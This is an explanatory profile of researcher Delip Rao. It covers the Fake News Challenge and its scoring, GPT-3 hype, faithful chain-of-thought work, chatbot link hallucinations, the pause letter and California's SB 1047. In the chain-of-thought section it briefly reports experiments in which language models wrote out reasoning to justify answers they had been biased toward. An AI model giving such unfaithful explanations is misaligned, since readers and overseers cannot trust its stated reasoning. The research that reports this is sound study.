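# Delip Rao's views on AI risk, regulation and open models

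## Who Delip Rao is, and the Fake News Challenge

Delip Rao is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He wrote a textbook on the subject with Brian McMahan and organised the 2017 Fake News Challenge with Dean Pomerleau. He often comments on AI on X and Substack.

Much of the debate Rao takes part in concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, even if its maker keeps the training data and code private. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

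### Career

Rao gives dates for most of his career in *Delip Rao*, a first-person profile on Office Hours. He studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras from 2004 to 2006, where he wrote a thesis on learning from mixed sources of knowledge. He then moved to Johns Hopkins University, where he earned a master's degree, completed his doctoral work except for the dissertation, and worked at the Human Language Technology Center of Excellence until 2011. Short biographies tend to list Google among his employers. The profile's dated entries for Google are two summer internships at Google Research, in 2007 and 2009, where he worked on extracting information from text, judging sentiment in several languages, and paraphrasing in more than thirty.

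From October 2011 to April 2013, he was a research scientist at Twitter, where he worked on problems including spam, impersonation and phishing. According to *Delip Rao*, a 2019 O'Reilly speaker biography, he was the first machine learning researcher on the company's antispam team. After a few months at the jobs site Glassdoor, he spent 2014 at Amazon, working on language understanding for the Echo speaker and its assistant, Alexa, in the product's early days.

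He founded the consultancy Joostware in December 2014 and ran it until January 2019. It built machine learning systems for large companies and start-ups, and he also did technical due diligence for investors. For a year during that time he also headed R7 Speech Sciences, which analysed spoken conversation. From January 2019 to August 2020 he was vice president of research at the AI Foundation, where he led work on generating and detecting artificial speech, text and video. He discussed both generation and detection in a May 2019 podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Fighting Fake News and Deep Fakes with Machine Learning with Delip Rao*. He founded Page Street Labs in October 2020. He has also been entrepreneur in residence at the Allen Institute for AI, though his profile gives no dates for the post.

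Rao and McMahan's textbook, *Natural Language Processing with PyTorch*, came out in February 2019. (PyTorch is a widely used programming library for neural networks.) The 254-page book puts implementation first and offers newcomers what Rao and McMahan call a "tasting table" of language processing and deep learning. The last chapter covers design patterns for language systems in production, and Rao had spent most of the decade working on such systems.

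Rao is connected to the University of Pennsylvania through Chris Callison-Burch, a professor of AI there, with whom he first published in 2008. Rao's ACL Anthology author page lists no papers between 2011 and 2023, then several with Callison-Burch and other Penn researchers on reasoning in language models, writing style and scientific claims.

### From a bet to a contest

Pomerleau, an entrepreneur and adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon University, saw political disinformation fill his Facebook feed during the 2016 US presidential campaign. He wondered whether machine learning could flag such stories, and made a bet about it with colleagues on Twitter. Accounts differ on which side he took. Fortis (2017), in *The Fake News Challenge Puts AI to the Test*, says he bet that nobody could do it. In The Register's *Roses are red, violets are blue, fake-news-detecting AI is fake news, too* (2017),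 Pomerleau says he thought it would be "trivial" to reuse spam-filtering techniques, and that he came to the project naively. Rao got in touch and offered to help. Some later biographies call Rao the founder, but according to Fortis, Pomerleau made the first move.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, shared Pomerleau's optimism. Late in 2016 he told journalists that machine learning able to squash fake news "either exists or can be developed". Wired cited the remark in its story on the contest's results, which survives in gotcha!'s version, *Humans Can't Expect AI to Just Fight Fake News for Them*.

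The organisers first planned for software that would label news stories true or fake with no human involved. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, criticised the plan in a blog post, calling the proposed "boolean fakeness indicator" problematic. Conversations with journalists and other researchers also led the organisers to doubt it. Some facts, such as the height of the Statue of Liberty, are easy to check, but others depend on anonymous sources or on whether two leaders have secretly fallen out, and no clean database of verified facts exists to train on. Rao told The Register in February 2017 that a system would need "a very subtle understanding and reasoning of the world". By then he and Pomerleau thought full automation was "virtually impossible" with the AI of the day, and said it might take artificial general intelligence.

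The contest's website gave more practical reasons, which The Register reproduced in *Humanity needs you... to build an AI bot* (2017). There was very little labelled data, nearly all of it was under copyright, and it came in too many forms to train on easily. People would also accuse any collection of "truth" labels of bias.

So the organisers picked a smaller task, stance detection. A program receives a headline and the body of an article, and decides whether the body agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses the same topic without taking a side, or is unrelated. A fact-checker looking into a claim could then see which articles support it and which dispute it, whereas a search engine would return them unsorted. Lipton approved of the change because he thought it better to begin with something "modest but concrete".

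Rao and Pomerleau had not entirely given up on verdicts, and their site outlined how a system might derive them from stances. If several high-credibility outlets ran stories disagreeing with a claim, the system would provisionally mark it false. It would do the same with a sensational claim, such as a prime minister's resignation, that appeared only in one disreputable outlet. The organisers called this method crude and meant it as a way to decide which claims a human should look at first. It also brings back a difficulty they had tried to avoid, because somebody has to decide which outlets are credible, and a list of credible outlets is as easy to call biased as a list of true statements.

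### The data and the winners

The data came from Emergent, a rumour-debunking project whose journalists had summarised each news article in a headline reflecting its stance. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers turned it into a test. They took 300 topics with 5 to 20 articles each, paired every article with every headline on its topic, and labelled the pairs. They created unrelated pairs by randomly matching headlines with articles on other topics. They put 200 topics in the training set and the other 100 in the test set, so that no system could score by remembering a story. Because the Emergent labels were public, the organisers also wrote 266 new examples to catch anyone who looked up the answers.

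One of the headlines read "Hundreds of Palestinians flee floods in Gaza as Israel opens dams". An article reporting the evacuation as fact agrees with it. An article that reports the Palestinian officials' account alongside Israel's denial discusses it. An article built around the Israeli statement that southern Israel has no dams disagrees with it. The disagreeing article ends by mentioning evacuated families and rising water, so a program that reads single sentences or counts shared words can easily misclassify it.

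The full collection had 75,385 pairs, of which 72.8% were labeled "unrelated", 17.7% "discuss", 7.4% "agree" and 2.0% "disagree". The training set, which Hugging Face still distributes as *FNC-1*, has 49,972 pairs in nearly the same proportions, with 1.7% labeled "disagree".

Registrations rose from 72 teams to 206 in under two weeks in February 2017, but far fewer teams finished. Riedel, Augenstein and colleagues (2017) count 50 active teams in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge*. The test ran for two days, from 31 May to 2 June. CodaLab (2017), which hosted it, hid the leaderboard so that nobody could tune a system to the answers. Each team could submit up to six times, and only its latest entry counted.

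A team from Talos Intelligence, a security subsidiary of Cisco, won with 82.02% under the name SOLAT in the SWEN. Baird (2017) explains in *Talos Targets Disinformation with Fake News Challenge Victory* that the team averaged two models, a neural network that read the words and a set of decision trees that used counts of overlapping words and phrases. Athene, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, came second with 81.97%, using the votes of five neural networks. University College London came third with 81.72%, using a single small network and little more than word counts. The organisers' baseline scored 75.20%.

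### A scoring rule that rewarded "discuss"

Three very different designs scored within a third of a point of one another, which is suspicious, but the scoring rule largely explains it. A system earned 0.25 points for correctly classifying a pair as related or unrelated. If the pair was related, it earned another 0.75 for the right stance. The final score was the share of available points it earned.

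Take 100 pairs in roughly the contest's proportions, and a system that separates related from unrelated perfectly but answers "discuss" for every related pair.

| True label | Pairs | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 73 | 18.25 | 18.25 |
| Discuss | 18 | 18.00 | 18.00 |
| Agree | 7 | 7.00 | 1.75 |
| Disagree | 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Total | 100 | 45.25 | 38.50 |

That gives a score of 85% to a system that never finds a disagreement. Hanselowski and colleagues put the score at 83.3% on the real test set, where "discuss" was a slightly smaller share of the related pairs. The winning entry scored 82.02%.

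The scoring rule partly worked as its designers intended. They gave unrelated pairs a low weight because there were so many of them, and a program that always answers "unrelated" scores only about 39%. But they weighted the three related stances equally, and "discuss" outnumbered "disagree" by more than six to one in the test set, so a system in doubt would generally score better by answering "discuss".

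Assuming perfect sorting of related from unrelated is generous, though. The table of right and wrong answers that Riedel and colleagues published for the London system allows a fairer comparison. If we keep that system's actual sorting, errors included, but change every stance it gave to "discuss", the score is 79.7%, or about sixth place. Telling the stances apart therefore added two points to its score. The system found 46 of the 697 disagreements in the test set, or 6.6%. The team called "agree" and "disagree" arguably the most interesting labels and its own results on them disappointing. It gathered from talking to the other leading teams that they had done little better.

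Hanselowski and colleagues proposed a different measure, the macro-averaged F1 score. For each label, F1 combines precision (how many of the system's "disagree" answers are right, for example) with recall (how many of the true disagreements it finds), and is low if either is low. The London system gave 107 "disagree" answers, 46 of them right, and its F1 for that label was 0.114. The macro-averaged score is the mean of the four labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. By this measure, always answering "discuss" scores 0.444, well below the top three systems, which score between 0.58 and 0.61.

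The new measure also changes the order of the three, with Athene first and Talos last. Several of the retrospective's authors, including Hanselowski, had built Athene, so they were proposing a measure under which their own entry wins. But that does not change the arithmetic, and *Transfer Learning from Transformers to Fake News Challenge Stance Detection (FNC-1) Task* (2019) repeats the objection.

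They also tested how well people do the task by having five raters label 200 pairs. The raters' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.686 overall but only 0.218 excluding unrelated pairs. Much of the difficulty was therefore in the task itself, and no choice of metric would have removed it. Even so, the raters' combined answers reached a macro F1 of 0.754, well above the machines' scores. On the contest's own metric, the same answers scored 0.859, barely higher than the winners.

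The systems relied too heavily on shared vocabulary, treated words like "reports" and "allegedly" as signs of "discuss", and often wrongly labeled pairs unrelated when the article used synonyms. When Hanselowski and colleagues tested the contest-trained models on reader comments from New York Times debates, the Talos system's macro F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.37.

Better language models later closed much of the gap. HyperAI's table *Fake News Detection On Fnc 1* lists a 2021 system by Sepúlveda-Torres and colleagues that scored 90.73% on the weighted score and found 63% of disagreements. HyperAI is an aggregator, so its table is a weaker source than the papers, but if those figures are right, stance detection was a reasonable first task and the tools for it came a few years later.

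### What Rao concluded about automated fact-checking

In 2017 Rao said that software should speed up the work of human fact-checkers, which was mostly manual. He told Wired that a false story caught in its first few hours can still be stopped, "but after 24 hours it becomes difficult to contain." He also thought technology would not be enough by itself. In his interview with Fortis, Rao, who had worked on spam at Twitter, compared fake news to the "Nigerian prince" email fraud, which mail providers fought with filters while the public learned to ignore the messages. He granted that fake news was a far harder problem. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, said in the same Wired story that nearly all the attention went to the supply of fake news and almost none to the demand for it. The comparison with spam also leaves out demand, since few people want spam but many want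 stories that flatter their side.

The organisers had planned further rounds, perhaps on images with overlaid text, but research attention moved to tasks that require evidence. Thorne, Vlachos, Cocarascu and colleagues (2018), in *Fact Extraction and VERification*, ran a contest on 185,445 claims. Systems had to use Wikipedia to label each claim supported, refuted or undecidable, and produce the sentences that justified the label. The test set had equal numbers of each label, so giving the same answer every time earned only a third of the points. The best entry scored 64.21%. At the accompanying workshop, Rao gave an invited talk titled "Call for Help: Putting Computation in Computational Fact Checking".

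Rao's pessimism about automatic verdicts was explicitly about the AI of 2017, and he has since returned to the subject with much stronger tools. Callison-Burch's group at the University of Pennsylvania now uses large language models to verify scientific claims. Rao is first author of *NSF-SciFy* (2025), written with Weiqiu You, Eric Wong and Callison-Burch, which the US defence research agency DARPA helped to fund. The four used language models to extract 2.8 million claims from 400,000 summaries of National Science Foundation grants. The extracted claims were mostly accurate, but the models missed a good many. The paper's three trial tasks are writing plain-language summaries, extracting claims and extracting research proposals, and none requires a model to judge whether a claim is true.

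## The limits of language models and the talk of doom

In July 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 went viral among technologists on Twitter. Many researchers, including Rao, used the word "hype" in their posts about it to temper expectations, and even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that there was too much hype. Within days Rao published *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, a long essay in his Substack newsletter that asked whether "hype" was the right word.

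### Hype in both directions

Rao thought GPT-3 was mostly not hype. He took the word to imply that people are amplifying something, often unjustly, and that it deserves less attention than it gets. He thought GPT-3 deserved plenty of attention, and that ignoring it because people were overselling it would be "throwing the champagne with the cork". Developers usually had to retrain earlier models on labelled data for each new task, but GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a couple of examples, an ability researchers call few-shot learning. OpenAI had built GPT-3 largely by scaling up the design of GPT-2, but the gain looked to Rao like a difference in kind.

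Rao had made that mistake himself. When a deep learning system won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, he saw the result as more of the same. He didn't correct himself until 2013 or 2014.

He also thought some people were amplifying GPT-3 "cluelessly or irresponsibly", with claims of sentience and general intelligence. He drew a grid to sort useful voices from useless ones. One axis ran from talking a technology up to talking it down, because even a dismissive post adds to the buzz on a social network. The other axis was how much direct experience or knowledge of the technology the speaker had.

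| | Talking it up | Talking it down |
|---|---|---|
| **More direct knowledge** | Its creators; inventors with uses for it; researchers who hope it will unblock their work; the few who see something others miss | People let down by earlier promises; people attached to their own past work; people who find it too slow or expensive today |
| **Less direct knowledge** | Investors; first-time users; people showing off early access; futurists | Cynics and contrarians; people who repost whoever they follow |

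Rao wanted readers to listen to both groups in the top row. He discounted investors, who often rely on social proof and fear of missing out. He found no useful information in the bottom right corner and advised readers to ignore cynics.

That advice is too hasty, because the grid rates speakers rather than their claims. A cynic who has never used a model can still be right that somebody picked the best outputs for a demo. Rao had not applied for access to GPT-3, because he didn't want to be bound by its terms of use, so his own place in the top row depended on his knowledge of the field. He did call the grid a thinking device and admitted that its placements reflected his biases.

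### What GPT-3 could not do

Much of the excitement came from videos of GPT-3 writing code or prose. Rao warned that the videos' makers had cherry-picked the results, lightly or heavily depending on the task, and that viewers should treat them as an upper bound on what the technology could do. GPT-3 could handle complicated patterns but fail to learn to reverse a string of characters, even after 10,000 examples.

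Rao concluded that GPT-3 worked best with a human in the loop. He thought calling such models "autonomous" would be an overreach "today", but refusing to use them because they made errors would be "just as silly". He suggested a business in which GPT-3 and people would label data together to train smaller, conventional models.

Rao found it absurd to claim that GPT-3 would create value on the scale of Bitcoin. He offered to bet anyone that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, would still be full of people helping with low-level bugs "for several years to come".

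Two more issues of the newsletter followed that year. In August, Rao used a viral post as a case study in GPT-3 hype. In November, he criticized comparisons of such models to the human brain or human intelligence as "flawed in a unique way". This objection does not rule out any forecast of what the models might eventually do.

After August 2022, Rao wrote an essay subtitled "Or What Happens if Attention (and Transformer) Is All We Need?" The transformer is the neural network design behind GPT-3, and the subtitle is a play on the title of the Google paper that introduced it. Researchers had built the transformer for translation, but *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) describes its spread to computer vision, autonomous driving and protein folding. In 2020, Rao had predicted something similar, that few-shot learning from images, speech and video would arrive in the early 2020s.

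He later wrote about a "post-LLM era". Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists an undated issue in which he asks what that era is, why it matters and whether it has begun. The phrase could mean the time since large language models arrived, or a time after something else replaces them.

### Six years on

Of Rao's examples, the reversed string has dated most obviously. A model that can write and run code can reverse a string with one line of Python. In his blog's review of 2025, the programmer Simon Willison called the February release of Claude Code the year's most impactful event. Claude Code is a coding agent, a system in which a language model writes code, runs it and fixes what fails. Such agents do much of the low-level debugging Rao had in mind when he offered his bet. But their breakthrough came nearly five years later, which probably counts as his "several years".

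His judgement on autonomy is also out of date, although he had limited it to the models of the day. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. The determinant of even a large table takes a modest number of additions and multiplications, but the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any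 polynomial in the table's size.

These results also bear on Rao's September 2024 remark that coding demos built on the snake game may show memorisation. The game is old and simple, and training data contains many versions of it. No model could have memorised a proof that nobody had written, so memorisation can't explain everything language models do. But Rao's remark was about one kind of demo, and it still holds there, because a working copy of a familiar game is weak evidence of ability even when the model that wrote it is capable. In November 2025, Rao praised Google's Gemini 3 after coding with it.

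### Reasoning that a solver can check

Rao's research since 2023 has dealt with a different kind of limit, how far anyone can trust or check a model's output. "Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (2023) has eight authors, with Qing Lyu first and Rao fifth.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The steps read like an explanation, but the model may have reached the answer another way. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers inserted deliberate mistakes into the written steps to measure how far the answer depended on them. Larger models' answers tended to depend less on the steps. The survey also describes experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models frequently wrote out reasoning to justify it.

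Lyu, Rao and their co-authors split the job into two steps. First, the language model translates the question into a formal language, which can be Python, Datalog for logical queries, or PDDL for planning problems. Then an ordinary program runs the translation and computes the answer.

Suppose that Ana has 12 apples, gives away a third of them and buys 5 more. The model might write:

- apples = 12
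- apples = apples - apples / 3
- apples = apples + 5

Python returns 13 by running exactly those lines, so a reader can see how it got the answer. The guarantee covers only the second step, running the code. If the model misreads the question and has Ana keep a third of the apples, the second line becomes apples / 3 and Python returns 9, which is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The lines also don't show why the model translated the question as it did.

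*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this brittleness as a general weakness of solver-based methods, along with information lost in translation and searches that grow exponentially as problems get harder. One partial remedy is to translate the question several times, solve each version and take the most common answer. This helps with random errors, but not when the model misreads a question the same way every time. Work on the translation step continues, and *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) cites the 2023 paper.

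The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. As in the Python example, a model writes in a formal language and a deterministic program does the part that has to be reliable. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, just as someone has to check that the Python describes the apples correctly.

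### Links to pages that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often the links in chatbots' answers don't work. They counted a link as non-resolving if it returned an error or failed to connect, except for one error code that websites often use to block bots. They then looked up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy, meaning the page had existed and gone offline, and hallucinated if the archive had none.

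Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of links did not resolve and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. Four of OpenAI's search models gave no stale links, so all their dead links were apparently invented. This suggests the models were generating addresses rather than taking them from search results, though Rao and colleagues couldn't see inside the systems to confirm it.

The hallucination figures are less reliable than the totals. The Wayback Machine has never archived some real pages, and when one of those goes offline it counts as hallucinated, which makes the rates too high. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but still describe the rates as conservative lower bounds.

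In their comparison of product types, deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for models that ran a single search. But the gap is mostly due to one Google product. There were only two such agents, and Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and hallucinated 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's hallucinated 3.5%, below the average for the single-search models.

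A second test used 168,021 links that three models gave in answer to experts' questions in 32 fields. About 8% of the links did not resolve. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where a false reference could do the most harm.

To reduce broken links, Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, a link checker of just 83 lines of Python, and let the models call it while answering 435 of the questions. Non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block bots, but an audit found that most of those links worked. The final figures are also not quite consistent, because the paper gives GPT-5.1 a hallucination rate of 1.8%, higher than its non-resolving rate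 of 0.6%, although hallucinated links are by definition a subset of non-resolving ones.

A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did worse with the same tool. It ran the checks but then proposed the same bad links again, and 48 hallucinated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. So this limit depends on the model and its tools, and better versions of both have already reduced it. All the models in the study are now at least a generation old.

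A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Rao and colleagues didn't test for this problem, which is similar to stance detection in the Fake News Challenge.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the signatories also wanted governments to make developers liable for harm, fund safety research and set up regulators. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

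The letter's main argument was that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks to humanity. Its closing lines, which the forum post *FLI open letter* reproduces, add that society has paused other potentially catastrophic technologies before, and that people could spend a long "AI summer" enjoying the systems they already had and adapting to them.

Some researchers whose work the letter cited disavowed it. Reuters reported their objections in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, along with critics' wider complaint that the institute prioritized imagined apocalypses over present harms such as racist and sexist bias. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of large language models.

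The complaint describes the letter's emphasis fairly, but its demands less accurately. A liability rule would apply to a discriminatory hiring system as much as to a catastrophic one, and a regulator could act on both. The critics have a better case against the pause, since stopping work on the next model would not reduce bias in the models people already use.

No pause followed. The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that more than 30,000 people had signed the letter, and that Tegmark had never expected it to stop the companies. He blamed a "race to the bottom", in which executives felt unable to stop while their competitors carried on. His explanation is that the companies failed to coordinate, which does not settle whether a pause would have been wise.

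Anthropic, which is in that race, has since said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most capable AI models. Akash quotes the statement in a forum post, *Akash's Shortform*, and notes that the company also committed to research on verification. Without a way to check that rivals have stopped too, each company has the reason to continue that Tegmark described.

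### Extinction risk and its critics

Two months after the letter, AI researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Critics often call such warnings doom framing, meaning that the warnings present AI mainly as a threat to human survival.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) objected, citing history, that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology and not from the technology itself. But somebody always controlled earlier technologies, and many who fear extinction expect AI systems that nobody can control, so history is a poor guide to that case. It does give good reason to worry about who controls AI in the meantime. The statement's signatories could agree, since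 they asked for extinction to be a priority alongside other large risks.

People who worry about AI are not necessarily hostile to it. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was very excited by the technical potential of recent language models, but that he had become less optimistic about society as he grew more optimistic about the technology. He had not been worried five years earlier.

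In September 2026 this argument reached a much larger public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, posted about his resignation. Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. These numbers are personal judgements, with no record of past cases to test them against. But they show that the fear is common among people who know the technology well, whose opinions would deserve serious attention under Rao's grid.

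Rao's own position is unclear. His GPT-3 essays came out more than two years before the letter, and the concerns he raised at the end of the first were bias, fairness, explainability, transparency and adversarial uses of machine learning. In another undated issue that Reletter lists, he describes "two movies with overlapping plot lines" playing at once on academic AI Twitter, "AI vs. Humans" and "Human-on-Human violence".

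Rao's description of the second film fits two readings equally well. The film could be about the harm people do to one another with AI, which is close to what Lazar and his co-authors feared, or about researchers attacking each other. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a 2022 talk in which Aaronson said that the two communities "despise each other".

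Rao's doubts about GPT-3, which he expressed in essays in 2020, are not conclusive. Carlini was not worried about AI that year either, but by 2025 he was.

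## Licensing, regulatory capture and California's SB 1047

Rao's views on regulation are even harder to establish. He has no known post or essay on licensing AI models, or on SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties and liability on developers of very large models. His name is not among the 228 entries on the *Open Letter* that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, but this is weak evidence of his position because many of the bill's opponents didn't sign the letter.

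### Permission, liability and disclosure

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs government permission before training or releasing a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked US senators for such a regime in May 2023, two months after the pause letter. Under SB 1047, developers would have judged for themselves whether a model was safe to release, without needing permission, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they were careless. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish what they do about safety.

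| | Licence | Duties with liability | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Altman's 2023 proposal | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| Who decides whether to release a model | A regulator | The developer, who may have to defend the decision in court | The developer |
| What the developer must do | Obtain approval | Take reasonable care, follow a safety protocol, hire an auditor | Publish its safety practices, report serious incidents |
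| Main sanction | No release | Damages, and penalties tied to the cost of training | Fines for failing to publish or report |

Licensing gives the most scope for abuse, since a regulator that can approve models can also delay a competitor's approval. Vice reported in 2023 that many AI researchers thought Altman's plan was anti-competitive because it would burden smaller companies, researchers and free open-source projects more than OpenAI. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) also called licensing anti-competitive, as well as impractical, but still recommended binding standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. So someone can oppose licensing and consistently support a good deal of other regulation.

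### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported it, many of the specifics came from three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. The bill included duties for developers and cloud computing providers, and a plan for a public computing cluster, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

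The final text of SB 1047 applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. In a large training run, an Nvidia H100, the standard chip of 2024, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The run would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the bill would apply, but only $69 million at $1, which would exempt the same model. Falling prices would therefore have exempted more models of a given size. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but it could not have lowered the dollar threshold.

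The bill also applied to anyone who trained one of these models further, but only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for the modified version.

The bill required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy, and build the capability to shut the model down fully. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that had released its weights did not have to shut down copies on other people's computers. Before release, developers had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it would also have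 required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

SB 1047 set a high bar for critical harm. The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. A biased hiring system or a flood of fake news stories would not have qualified.

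If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, that is at most about $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, on top of any damages.

### Amendments and the veto

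Much of the argument about SB 1047 concerned provisions that Wiener later removed. Early drafts would have set up an agency called the Frontier Model Division and made developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. A separate Brookings analysis of misrepresentations of the bill lists opponents' claims about perjury and the "kill switch" among the four most significant. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest developer who misjudged a model's dangers would not have committed it. But the drafts did have real faults, according to the same analysis. Under the 16 May 2024 version, someone could have altered another developer's model indefinitely and the original developer would still have been liable.

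The thresholds for further training dealt with that fault. In August Wiener also dropped the perjury clause and the new agency, leaving a smaller Board of Frontier Models. He limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty to take reasonable care. Before the legislature voted, Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that OpenAI still opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

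The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger, since better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. But without size thresholds, the bill would have applied to thousands of small developers, whom many of its opponents said they wanted to protect.

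SB 53 followed a year later. TechBriefly (2025) reports that prominent AI companies must publish documents on their safety practices and can report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. Its most extensive duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at that threshold. Unlike SB 1047, the law imposes no general duty of care. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, and contrasts it with the period when OpenAI openly advocated licences.

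### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the regulation that governs them to their own advantage. Several people who signed the veto letter made this charge in their comments. Shivani Mitra of Nous Research, a start-up that builds open models, called SB 1047 "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies". Brian Chau's newsletter, From the New World, argued at more length that the compliance burden and a new agency would entrench large firms. The argument has three premises: compliance has fixed costs, large laboratories bear them more easily, and those laboratories help write the rules.

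Compliance has fixed costs. A safety protocol, an annual audit and a team of lawyers cost about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Large laboratories can also bear such costs more easily. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.5% of a $1 billion training budget, 5% of a $100 million budget and 250% of a $2 million budget. Without thresholds, that cost would have been ruinous for the company with $2 million. But SB 1047 would have exempted that company, along with one that spent $90 million. The burden would have fallen hardest on a company just over the threshold, which could still raise $100 million for a single training run. The thresholds would therefore have removed most of the direct harm to small firms, though a mid-sized challenger could fairly complain.

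The evidence on who wrote the rules is mixed. Large firms mostly fought the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Meta's warning to lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google complained that the state would become one of the world's least favourable places for AI. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders sent their own letter opposing it. Even the veto letter, which complains about monopolies, was signed by three people who listed Meta as their employer, two who listed Nvidia, and one each from Google, OpenAI and IBM, though they may have been speaking only for themselves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a professor at New York University.

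Anthropic is the best case for the capture theory. The company asked for changes to the bill in July 2024 and got several of them. By the time Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* appeared, Anthropic had concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. However, the changes lightened the bill's duties for everyone it applied to, and a company trying to shut out rivals would more likely have asked for heavier ones. Aaronson notes that Wiener revised the bill after consulting nearly every faction in AI, which makes it hard to call any one company its author.

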